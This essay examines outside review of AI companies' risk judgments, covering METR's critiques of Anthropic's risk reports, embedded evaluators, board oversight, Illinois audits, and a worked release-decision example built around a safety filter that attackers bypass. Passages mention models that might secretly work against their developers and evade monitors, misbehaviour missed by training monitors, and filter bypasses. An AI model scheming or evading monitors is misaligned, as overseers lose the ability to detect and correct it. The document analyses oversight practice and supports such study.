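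| Right to publish | The reviewer decides what to publish, apart from secrets of kinds listed beforehand, and marks every cut | It delays the report until after the decision |
| Back-checks | A second party repeats a random share of the tests, unannounced | It chooses the checker, or learns which tests to expect |
| Duty to respond | Whoever makes the decision answers each finding in writing before making it | It thanks the reviewer and promises to consider the findings |

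## Outside review at AI companies

AI companies have begun letting outsiders check their judgments about risk, mostly on terms the companies set. Anthropic publishes regular reports rating the chance that its models will contribute to a catastrophe. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as "very low". This is the risk that AI that can do AI researchers' work could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to deal with the consequences.

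Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, couldn't easily replace even the company's entry-level researchers. Anthropic could no longer use most of its tests to settle the question, because the model had reached the top of their range, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined this part of the report between March and May 2026. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the results would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%.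 METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants initially chose something other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

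METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. The follow-up could still have biased the result. Suppose four employees misread the question, and two overstated the model's ability while two understated it. If the company questions only people who gave alarming answers, it corrects the first two errors and leaves the others in place. The four errors canceled out before the follow-up, but the two that remain both favor the company.

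The survey's wording also favored a reassuring answer. One table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor problem and was more concerned about whether employees can judge such things at all. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Those programmers overrated AI, so the trial is a reason to distrust the survey but not to assume that it understated the risk.

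METR also objected that the danger could remain even if full automation were ruled out. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Its own tests persuaded it, along with the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating an important field. This is good evidence about the model, but a company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have months of public use to draw on.

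Anthropic could veto the review, but METR was free to tell people it was writing one, so a veto would have been conspicuous. Anthropic removed nothing. METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections to the report, stating that one employee had never directly answered and adding the word "modest" to the description of the improved tools. These would make the report more accurate but would not affect its rating.

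Anthropic made a more serious error in a part of the report that METR didn't review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people who rated or tested Anthropic's models had used them for 11 months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's February report didn't consider the risk from the platforms these people used. Anthropic later found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". A reviewer who checks only the reasoning in a report is unlikely to find a danger that its writers didn't consider.

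### The August report and the factor of two

Anthropic changed its method in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). It still asked staff for their views, but put more weight on measurements of how good its models were at research and how fast they were improving. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a new test in which a model has to find the root cause of problems Anthropic's staff have already solved. An unreleased system called Model 2 got 62.8% right. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

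METR's criticism may have encouraged the change, but Anthropic had another reason to make it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic was also already collecting some of this evidence in the spring, when it sent scores from an index of overall model ability to METR for the earlier review.

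Measurements also leave room for judgment. Model 2 scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5, another leading Anthropic model, on the root-cause test, but only 1.5 points higher on the index, a gap Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. Someone wanting to play down Model 2 could prefer the index in good faith, perhaps because it covers more skills. By writing down the 85% figure, Anthropic has at least made it harder to decide later that a high score doesn't matter.

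The report also used a revised threshold, under which the early warning sign is AI doubling the pace of AI progress. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it put the central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the confidential figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

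The distinction matters because Anthropic planned to have protections in place by the time its models reached the threshold, including ambitious security projects and a system for logging and checking all critical AI development. A speedup of 1.97 has practically the same consequences as one of 2.03, but under Anthropic's rule the protections are due only at the higher figure. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so its public statement was defensible. But readers of the public version couldn't see how close the estimate was to the threshold.

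METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months after the date it assessed.

Anthropic also asked one of its own models, Mythos 5, to criticize the August report. According to The Next Web, the model spent 24 minutes searching internal messages, documents and code for anything the draft misrepresented or left out. It found the draft largely faithful, but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had cut an informative incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It said two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but published the report anyway.

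This shows that a company's model can produce specific criticism of the company and that the company may publish it, but not that the criticism changed Anthropic's assessment. If a rule had required Anthropic to answer each objection before publication, it would have had to either delay the report or explain why the objections could wait.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. The team has six members, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace. They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and the company encourages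 its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

Anthropic gave up its right to veto what this team publishes. It can still require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Unlike a bank, which can't choose its regulator or dismiss the examiners, Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement.

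Anthropic argues that evaluators should have this access so that they understand its systems about as well as the company does, since it can't publish everything that bears on the systems' safety. The factor of two supports this argument, because METR could describe the company's private doubts only after reading the confidential report.

The first large report to come from this access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and looked at internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

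METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 1). That is just under a doubling, but the true figure could easily be higher. METR's access therefore replaced a flat "not yet" with an estimate and a range, but didn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

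Readers can't check much of the work behind that estimate. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that this was confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, particularly in a report about what speeds up AI research. The case also shows that a redaction category can sound narrow and still cover most of the evidence that matters for a particular question.

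METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which lets readers see how much they are taking on trust. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an outside expert who hasn't seen it can't tell whether METR chose the best one.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of a reviewer's independence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report for METR under the older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three reviewers had worked only from its internal version of the report, so they had less confidential information to reveal than the embedded team.

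### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, too thinly staffed and too dependent on the company's permission to be a real check. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have to step aside.

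Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms, and some of the later facts weaken the argument. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the October assessment, although it used Anthropic's models for free. In August METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it can hire more people and doesn't need a company's fee. It has also published conclusions that were presumably unwelcome to Anthropic.

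Social ties remain a problem. Familiarity seems to have made Italian towns' auditors lenient, and METR's staff share a building with some of the industry they assess. METR could test for this effect by asking a few qualified people who have never worked at Anthropic to estimate the same risk from the same files. If the embedded team's estimates were consistently lower, either familiarity had biased the team or the team had learned something that isn't in the files.

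METR's independence has also not yet been tested in the hardest case, where a reviewer finds that a company should withdraw its best model. In the spring and again in November, METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that catastrophic risk was low. That kind of criticism is much easier for a reviewer to publish, and for a company to accept, than a call for withdrawal.

Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. They have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Accenture set up a business group in 2025 to help clients adopt Anthropic's models, so part of its business depends on those models selling well. An alarming report could hurt that business even if the evaluators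 have nothing to do with the group.

### OpenAI's narrower terms

On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's pledge by promising that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, describes separate projects, each with an agreed scope.

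Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers by examining four claims: that training didn't reward such behavior, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Checking these claims is a good reason for deep access. An outsider could check much of the second by testing a finished model, but would need training records for the first and logs of internal use for the third.

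*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the terms of Apollo's project. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but it can't ask for them solely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo will publish two reports and can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused.

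This rule protects OpenAI from rumors and mistaken employees, but it works badly for interest-driven belief. Suppose two engineers tell Apollo that a monitor missed a serious failure, while their managers sincerely regard the failure as trivial. The managers will see no reason to confirm the engineers' account. Apollo can look for proof in the logs, but the engineers' claim may be a judgment about what the logs mean. In that case, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

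METR's first project covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. METR will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and it can set its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI and METR agreed on the run beforehand, and METR needs OpenAI's agreement to follow a worrying lead into another run.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, has a role closer to a contractor's. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is a sign of independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if it might sell to it later.

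Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the four organizations good choices, but objects that their access is limited to agreed projects, when Altman promised employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that the accord commits companies to less than Altman promised, and that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still widen access.

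A company also has a legitimate reason to limit what outsiders see, because secrets are more likely to leak when more people have access to them. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI could reduce this risk by having evaluators work on company equipment, as Anthropic does, without limiting in advance which questions they may pursue.

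### Bodies with formal power

Embedded evaluators can publish criticism but can't stop a release. Anthropic and OpenAI each have an internal body with more authority.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's plan to go public. The trust can order an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. It had not ordered one for the August report, even though Anthropic had just corrected its February rating and admitted that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. Mowshowitz argues that the trust should order one next time. Such a review would add to METR's work because people with no direct stake in Anthropic stock would choose the reviewer and the question.

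OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of the company's directors, has had the power since 2024 to delay a model's release until the company deals with the committee's safety concerns. In November 2025, its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing confidentiality.

Outsiders therefore can't point to a release decision that either body changed. The trustees and directors may approve whatever management proposes. But managers who expect the committee to object may fix a problem before it sees the plan, in which case its votes wouldn't show that influence. OpenAI could publish the number of releases the committee has delayed or attached conditions to, without naming the models or revealing technical secrets.

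The table applies the earlier checklist for appointing a reviewer to these arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Trust and committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement | OpenAI chose Apollo, for four months | Sitting trustees choose new ones; OpenAI's directors staff the committee |
| Payment | No fee for the October assessment, but free use of models | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock |
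| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, records and researchers | Largely what management presents |
| Right to publish | No veto; METR can comment on redactions | Apollo can explain redactions, but needs confirmation or proof of what staff say | Both work mostly in private |
| Back-checks | None announced | None announced | The trust can order an outside review |
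| Duty to respond | Anthropic decides whether to act | OpenAI decides whether to act | The committee can delay a release |

The embedded arrangements do best on access and worst on appointment and back-checks. Back-checks would be easier to fix than appointment. METR's main estimate for Anthropic relied on the index of model ability, and Bot Mutiny reports that different ways of analyzing the scores gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. Having a second team reanalyze the same confidential data, without knowing METR's answer, would show how much the result depended on METR's choices.

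### Who will choose the Illinois auditors?

Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first such requirement in any American state. Because the audits are mandatory, a company can't lawfully stop them when the findings become uncomfortable, as it could with a voluntary arrangement.

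The value of the audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors. If each developer hires its own, Illinois will have an arrangement much like Gujarat's old one, which produced reports too unreliable for the regulator to use. Reputation might keep AI auditors more honest, since many journalists and researchers will read what they publish. But it could also make them more lenient, because a firm known for harsh findings might lose every client in an industry with only a handful of developers.

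Illinois could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a shared fund. But few organizations have the skills to audit AI companies, and the best qualified already work with those companies. METR, for example, has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Barring everyone with such ties might leave only auditors who don't understand the technology.

As a reasonable compromise, the state could pair a specialist evaluator with an audit firm that has no other business with AI companies. The specialist would judge the technical evidence, and the audit firm would check whether the company had withheld records, reworded a commitment or questioned only the employees who gave alarming answers. People who know little about AI can do much of the audit firm's work. For example, anyone who compared the 16 original survey answers with Anthropic's published summary could have noticed that the summary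 left out one of the "no" answers.

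## Running the practices on one AI release decision

An outside auditor usually sees a release decision only after the company has chosen a date and written its own account of the risks. Most of the other practices have to start earlier. The decision below and all its figures are invented.

An AI lab has built a model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A filter should stop people from using it to attack systems they don't own, but nobody is sure the filter is good enough. A competitor will launch a similar model in 28 days, and the head of product wants to release this one to everyone on day 26.

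The lab could also hold the model back for ten weeks while engineers build a second filter, or release it only to vetted customers. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations in September 2026, and gave only a small group of trusted testers its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. Holding a model back also carries some risk, because the lab's own staff keep using it.

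The chief executive of the invented lab makes the final decision, much as at real labs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) normally leaves the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders advises the company's leadership, which decides. At the invented lab, a release secretary who reports to the board and gets no launch bonus runs the procedure.

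| Step | Owner | Days | Person-days | Written product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate facts from acceptable risk | The board | 1–2 | 3 | One page with the factual questions and the highest acceptable risk |
| Fix the forecasts and the rule | Release secretary | 3 | 3 | The product team's dated forecast and the decision rule |
| Take base rates | An analyst outside the product team | 4–7 | 6 | A list of past filters and what happened to each |
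| Write the opposing case | A security engineer outside the product team | 8–11 | 6 | A four-page memo |
| Hear critics and dissenters | A board member | 12–15 | 12 | A numbered list of objections |
| Obtain outside review | An outside evaluator | 1–21 | 30 | A report that the evaluator may publish |
| Record the decision and the replies | Chief executive | 22–24 | 5 | The decision, with an answer to each objection |

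### Setting the limit before anyone forecasts

The board wants to know how likely it is that someone will use the model for an attack that does at least $1 billion of damage. It splits this into two factual questions. The first is whether anyone will find a bypass within 90 days. A bypass is a single method that gets the model to complete at least 10 of 50 fixed attack tasks. The second is whether, if a bypass is found, someone will use it for an attack of that size before the lab closes it. The board multiplies the two probabilities to get the risk, and critics can challenge each one separately.

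The board then decides to accept a risk below 2%, a figure used here to keep the arithmetic simple and not as a recommendation. No test result can supply this number. OpenAI faced a similar choice with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back in September 2026. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, quotes the company's head of safety systems on the trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness" when the task gets difficult.

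If the board waited for the forecasts before setting its limit, a forecast of 2.5% would tempt it to choose 3%. It also has to decide in advance whether the competitor's launch can justify a higher limit. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had changed its rules so that it could consider releasing a riskier model if a rival had already released a similar one. This is a reasonable argument, since holding a model back prevents little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But almost any lab in a race can make it, and nobody at the invented lab has tested the competitor's model. The board therefore decides that only it may raise the limit on these grounds, and only after someone has tested that model. Anthropic's policy similarly requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers.

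The lab may make the widest release whose risk is below 2%, and must hold the model back if neither release qualifies. The product team forecasts a 10% chance of a bypass and a 10% chance that a bypass leads to a serious attack, so the overall risk is 1%. On that forecast, the lab can release the model to everyone. The chief executive writes down that she would do so if she were deciding today, seals the note and tells nobody.

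Five forecasters from outside the product team will make the estimates used in the decision, after they have seen the base rates and written down their reasons. An experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, supports this order. They asked 325 people for their thoughts on four political issues, such as capital punishment, and scored how well each answer handled competing considerations, from 1 to 7. Expecting to justify their views to a stranger whose politics they didn't know raised the average score from 1.56 to 2.05 among people who wrote their thoughts before taking a position. It lowered the score from 1.64 to 1.39 among those who had to take a position first, because they spent their effort defending what they had already said.

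People who knew the stranger's politics and hadn't yet taken a position shifted their views toward the stranger's, which is why the chief executive keeps her preference to herself. Tetlock and colleagues measured how complex people's thoughts were, not whether their judgments were right, so the lab can't assume its forecasts will be more accurate. But asking for reasons before figures takes almost no effort.

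### Where the decision changes

The table gives the chance of a bypass, the chance that it leads to a serious attack, and the resulting risk. From the second row on, the figures are medians of the five forecasters' estimates. For simplicity, they assume that a bypass is equally dangerous whoever has access.

| After this step | Release to everyone | Vetted customers only | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
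| Product team's forecast | 10% × 10% = 1% | 3% × 10% = 0.3% | Everyone |
| Base rates | 25% × 10% = 2.5% | 5% × 10% = 0.5% | Vetted customers |
| Opposing case | 30% × 10% = 3% | 8% × 10% = 0.8% | Vetted customers |
| Critics and dissenters | 30% × 20% = 6% | 8% × 20% = 1.6% | Vetted customers |
| Outside review | 40% × 20% = 8% | 15% × 20% = 3% | Neither |
| Faster shutdown | 40% × 10% = 4% | 15% × 10% = 1.5% | Vetted customers |

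Checking base rates is the first practice to change the decision. The analyst finds that attackers bypassed four of the lab's 12 earlier filters within 90 days. If the true rate were 10%, as the product team believes, four or more of the 12 would fail only about 3% of the time. The team replies that the new filter reads whole conversations instead of single messages. Attackers bypassed only one of the five earlier filters that read whole conversations, but five is a small sample, and the forecasters settle on a 25% chance that the new filter will be bypassed within 90 days. That estimate raises the risk of a full release above the limit.

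The head of product then privately lists the weaknesses in her plan, and a security engineer who didn't work on the release writes the full case against it. The lab needs the engineer's memo even if the product team has already written a careful safety document. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a full evidence-based argument about the risk. Such an argument is valuable, but people who spend weeks building a case for safety are preparing one side, as the mock prosecutors and defenders did. The engineer notices that the testers always attacked the filter in a single session, though a real attacker could spread the work over many. The estimates rise, but the decision stays the same.

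A board member asks 20 qualified employees for their private views and finds four who would hold the model back. She invites two of them to a meeting with a three-person decision red team. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* recommends rating each question separately, starting with any make-or-break question, and leaving the overall verdict until all the ratings are displayed. She runs the meeting that way, so nobody can argue for or against the launch while the group is still discussing the filter.

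The dissenter who runs the monitoring system shows that the lab took an average of nine days to close the last three bypasses, not the two days the forecasters had assumed. The forecasters then double their estimate of the chance that a bypass leads to a serious attack. The red team also objects that thieves could steal the model itself, but the chief executive rejects this as a reason to delay, because the model will be on the same servers whether or not the lab releases it.

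Staff concerns can stop a real release at an awkward time. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced concerns, and announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). But the model had also scored poorly on alignment tests (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026), so it isn't clear how much the researchers' concerns added to the case for holding it back.

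The outside review finishes last but has to start on day 1, because contracts and access take time. Anthropic's policy shows how easily a review can come too late. When Anthropic sends a risk report for full external review, the reviewers receive it within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By the time they comment, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move toward finishing these reviews before the board and the trust finish theirs.

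The invented lab can't fit a 30-day review into its schedule, so it asks for a narrower one. The evaluator repeats a random fifth of the filter tests, then tries the attack from the engineer's memo. After four days, the evaluator gets through the filter from a vetted customer's account. This raises the estimated risk of the limited release to 3%, so the rule now forbids both kinds of release.

The evaluator's finding blocks the limited release only because the dissenter had already spoken. Without her nine days, the risk would have been 15% × 10% = 1.5%, and the release would have gone ahead. If the lab later reviews which steps were worthwhile, it shouldn't credit only the last one.

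Splitting the question in two also helps the lab find a remedy. The second filter is ten weeks away, but an on-call team and an automatic shutdown could bring the response time back to two days. Setting them up takes 12 days and uses extra computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring in August 2026 added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The forecasters lower their estimate only after three unannounced drills, because Edinburgh's tram planners counted on precautions they didn't complete in time. The lab releases the model to vetted customers on day 36, eight days after the competitor's launch, and everyone else waits for the second filter.

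The chief executive's record responds to all 11 objections. She changed the plan in response to four, rejected six with reasons, and left one open until a named date. Her sealed note, also in the file, shows that the procedure changed her decision. In 90 days the lab can score the forecast of a bypass among vetted customers, but not the 1.5% risk estimate, because a single release without a disaster provides almost no evidence about a risk that small.

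### When there are only two days

A lab sometimes has to decide quickly, for example when attackers have broken the filter on its current model and only the new model fixes the problem. A competitor's launch that everyone has known about for a month doesn't justify a rushed decision. Someone other than the proposer should decide which cases are urgent, or every launch will be treated as an emergency.

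The lab should keep the risk limit, the rule and the table of past filters, which take almost no time if they are already up to date. The forecasters should still spend 20 minutes writing down why they might be wrong before they give figures. A board member should ask qualified staff what worries them, because someone may know something that isn't in any document. A one-page record is also worth writing. The lab can drop the long memo, the red team and the outside review.

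If the lab drops the review, it should not release the model to everyone, regardless of the forecasts, because it can widen a limited release later but can't undo an attack. OpenAI acted on incomplete evidence in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, expanded its testing, and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

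In the invented case, a lab using the short version would catch the base rate and probably the slow monitoring. It would estimate the risk of the limited release at 5% × 20% = 1% and allow the release, though the full procedure gives 3%. The lab should therefore complete the missing steps within a few weeks of an emergency release, and commit in advance to withdrawing access if the risk turns out to be above the limit.

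### Signs that the procedure has become a ritual

A lab can carry out every step and still learn nothing. Someone outside management can look for these signs in the records:

- Objections never change a plan. The sealed notes make this easy to count, but it takes patience. Even after 20 decisions without a change, the procedure could still be changing up to about 14% of decisions. Teams may also be fixing problems before the review, which earlier drafts of their plans would show.
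- The proposer chooses the critics. The invitations will show this after a single meeting.
- The review starts after the company has announced a date. By then the reviewers' colleagues have taken a public position, and the people in the 1989 experiment who had to do that first mostly defended it.
- Forecasts cluster just below the limit, as the pollution readings did in Gujarat. Several forecasts of 1.9% under a 2% limit should prompt a second look.
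- The company rewrites its rules when they are about to bind.

That last sign is hard to interpret. Anthropic's changelog lists five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and two of them revised the threshold for automated research. The July revision clarified that AI speeding up research would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed. A month later, Anthropic reported that it was still below the threshold, and its confidential estimate was only just below it.

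Anthropic published the change and justified it by saying that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which has been difficult to define. Other revisions gave outsiders more power, such as letting the trust request an external review. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who normally apply the policy, also propose changes to it, which the board must approve. A lab can reduce suspicion by barring changes to a rule while a decision under it is pending.

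### Testing the procedure on smaller decisions

Nobody has shown that this sequence of steps improves decisions at an AI company. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review describes the most similar published protocol and reports a venture capital firm's favorable impressions of it, but acknowledges that measuring its effects will take years. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) argues that reforms meant to make intelligence analysts more accountable should be tested in carefully controlled field trials, because accountability can also do harm.

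A lab could run this kind of trial on its smaller decisions, such as connecting a model to a new tool, raising a usage limit or loosening a filter for one customer. The person in charge of each decision first records what they intend to do. Someone outside the team then randomly assigns the decision to the two-day procedure or the lab's usual process, and the lab counts how often the final decision differs from the intended one.

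Suppose the usual process changes 5% of decisions and the lab wants to be able to detect a rise to 15%. The number of decisions needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85)]² / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 140

The 0.10 is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false positive, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. A lab with ten major releases a year would need 28 years to collect 280 decisions, but it might make that many small decisions in a year. If the procedure changed 25% of decisions, about 49 decisions per group would be enough.

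Managers who use the procedure one week may think differently the next, even without it, which would make the two groups look more alike. The lab could avoid this by assigning whole teams to one group or the other, but decisions made by the same team tend to resemble each other. With 14 decisions per team and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the lab would need 1 + 13 × 0.05 = 1.65 times as many decisions, or about 231 per group.

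A changed decision isn't necessarily a better one, since a procedure that overturned plans by tossing a coin would score very well on this measure. The lab should also count the security incidents that follow, but these are rarer, and detecting a fall in the incident rate from 4% to 2% takes about 1,140 decisions per group. An easier check is to have experts judge a sample of the changes without knowing which group each came from. Even a clear success might not carry over to major releases, where people have much more to gain from approving the plan.

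### What the procedure costs

At $2,000 a day, the 65 person-days of work cost $130,000, which is trivial next to the cost of the delay. Suppose a full release earns $5 million a week and a limited one $1 million. The lab then gives up about $40 million by releasing to vetted customers on day 36 and to everyone around day 94, instead of to everyone on day 26. In return, the chance of a $1 billion attack falls from 8% to 1.5%, which reduces the expected damage by about $65 million. The trade looks good overall, but most of that benefit goes to other people, while the lab bears the whole $40 million.

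Real labs face this pressure. Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused some of its work a month earlier, days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

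Some delays will also be false alarms. If the true risk of a full release was 1%, the invented lab gave up $40 million to avoid at most about $10 million in expected damage, and it kept the tool from people who would have used it to repair software. The lab will probably never find out whether the risk was that low. This is a reason to check the forecasters for pessimism as carefully as the product team for optimism.

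Every extra reader makes a leak more likely. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising its fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and now promises them to at least 200 employees, partly because the company is growing and some of the information is very sensitive. But its policy relies on employees who have read the full version to object if the public version is misleading. A lab can limit the damage from a leak by giving each critic only the files relevant to the question, as long as the critic can ask for more and the record lists every refusal.

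The lab could also use the thick file at the end to defend a decision that the chief executive made before day 1. She could hold every meeting, answer every objection politely and release the model as planned, and the lab would have better evidence of its diligence to show a court or a journalist than if it had done nothing. The sealed note helps only if she writes it honestly and someone outside her control can read it. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that no private company should make it. The same objection applies to the invented lab, because its own board chose the 2%.
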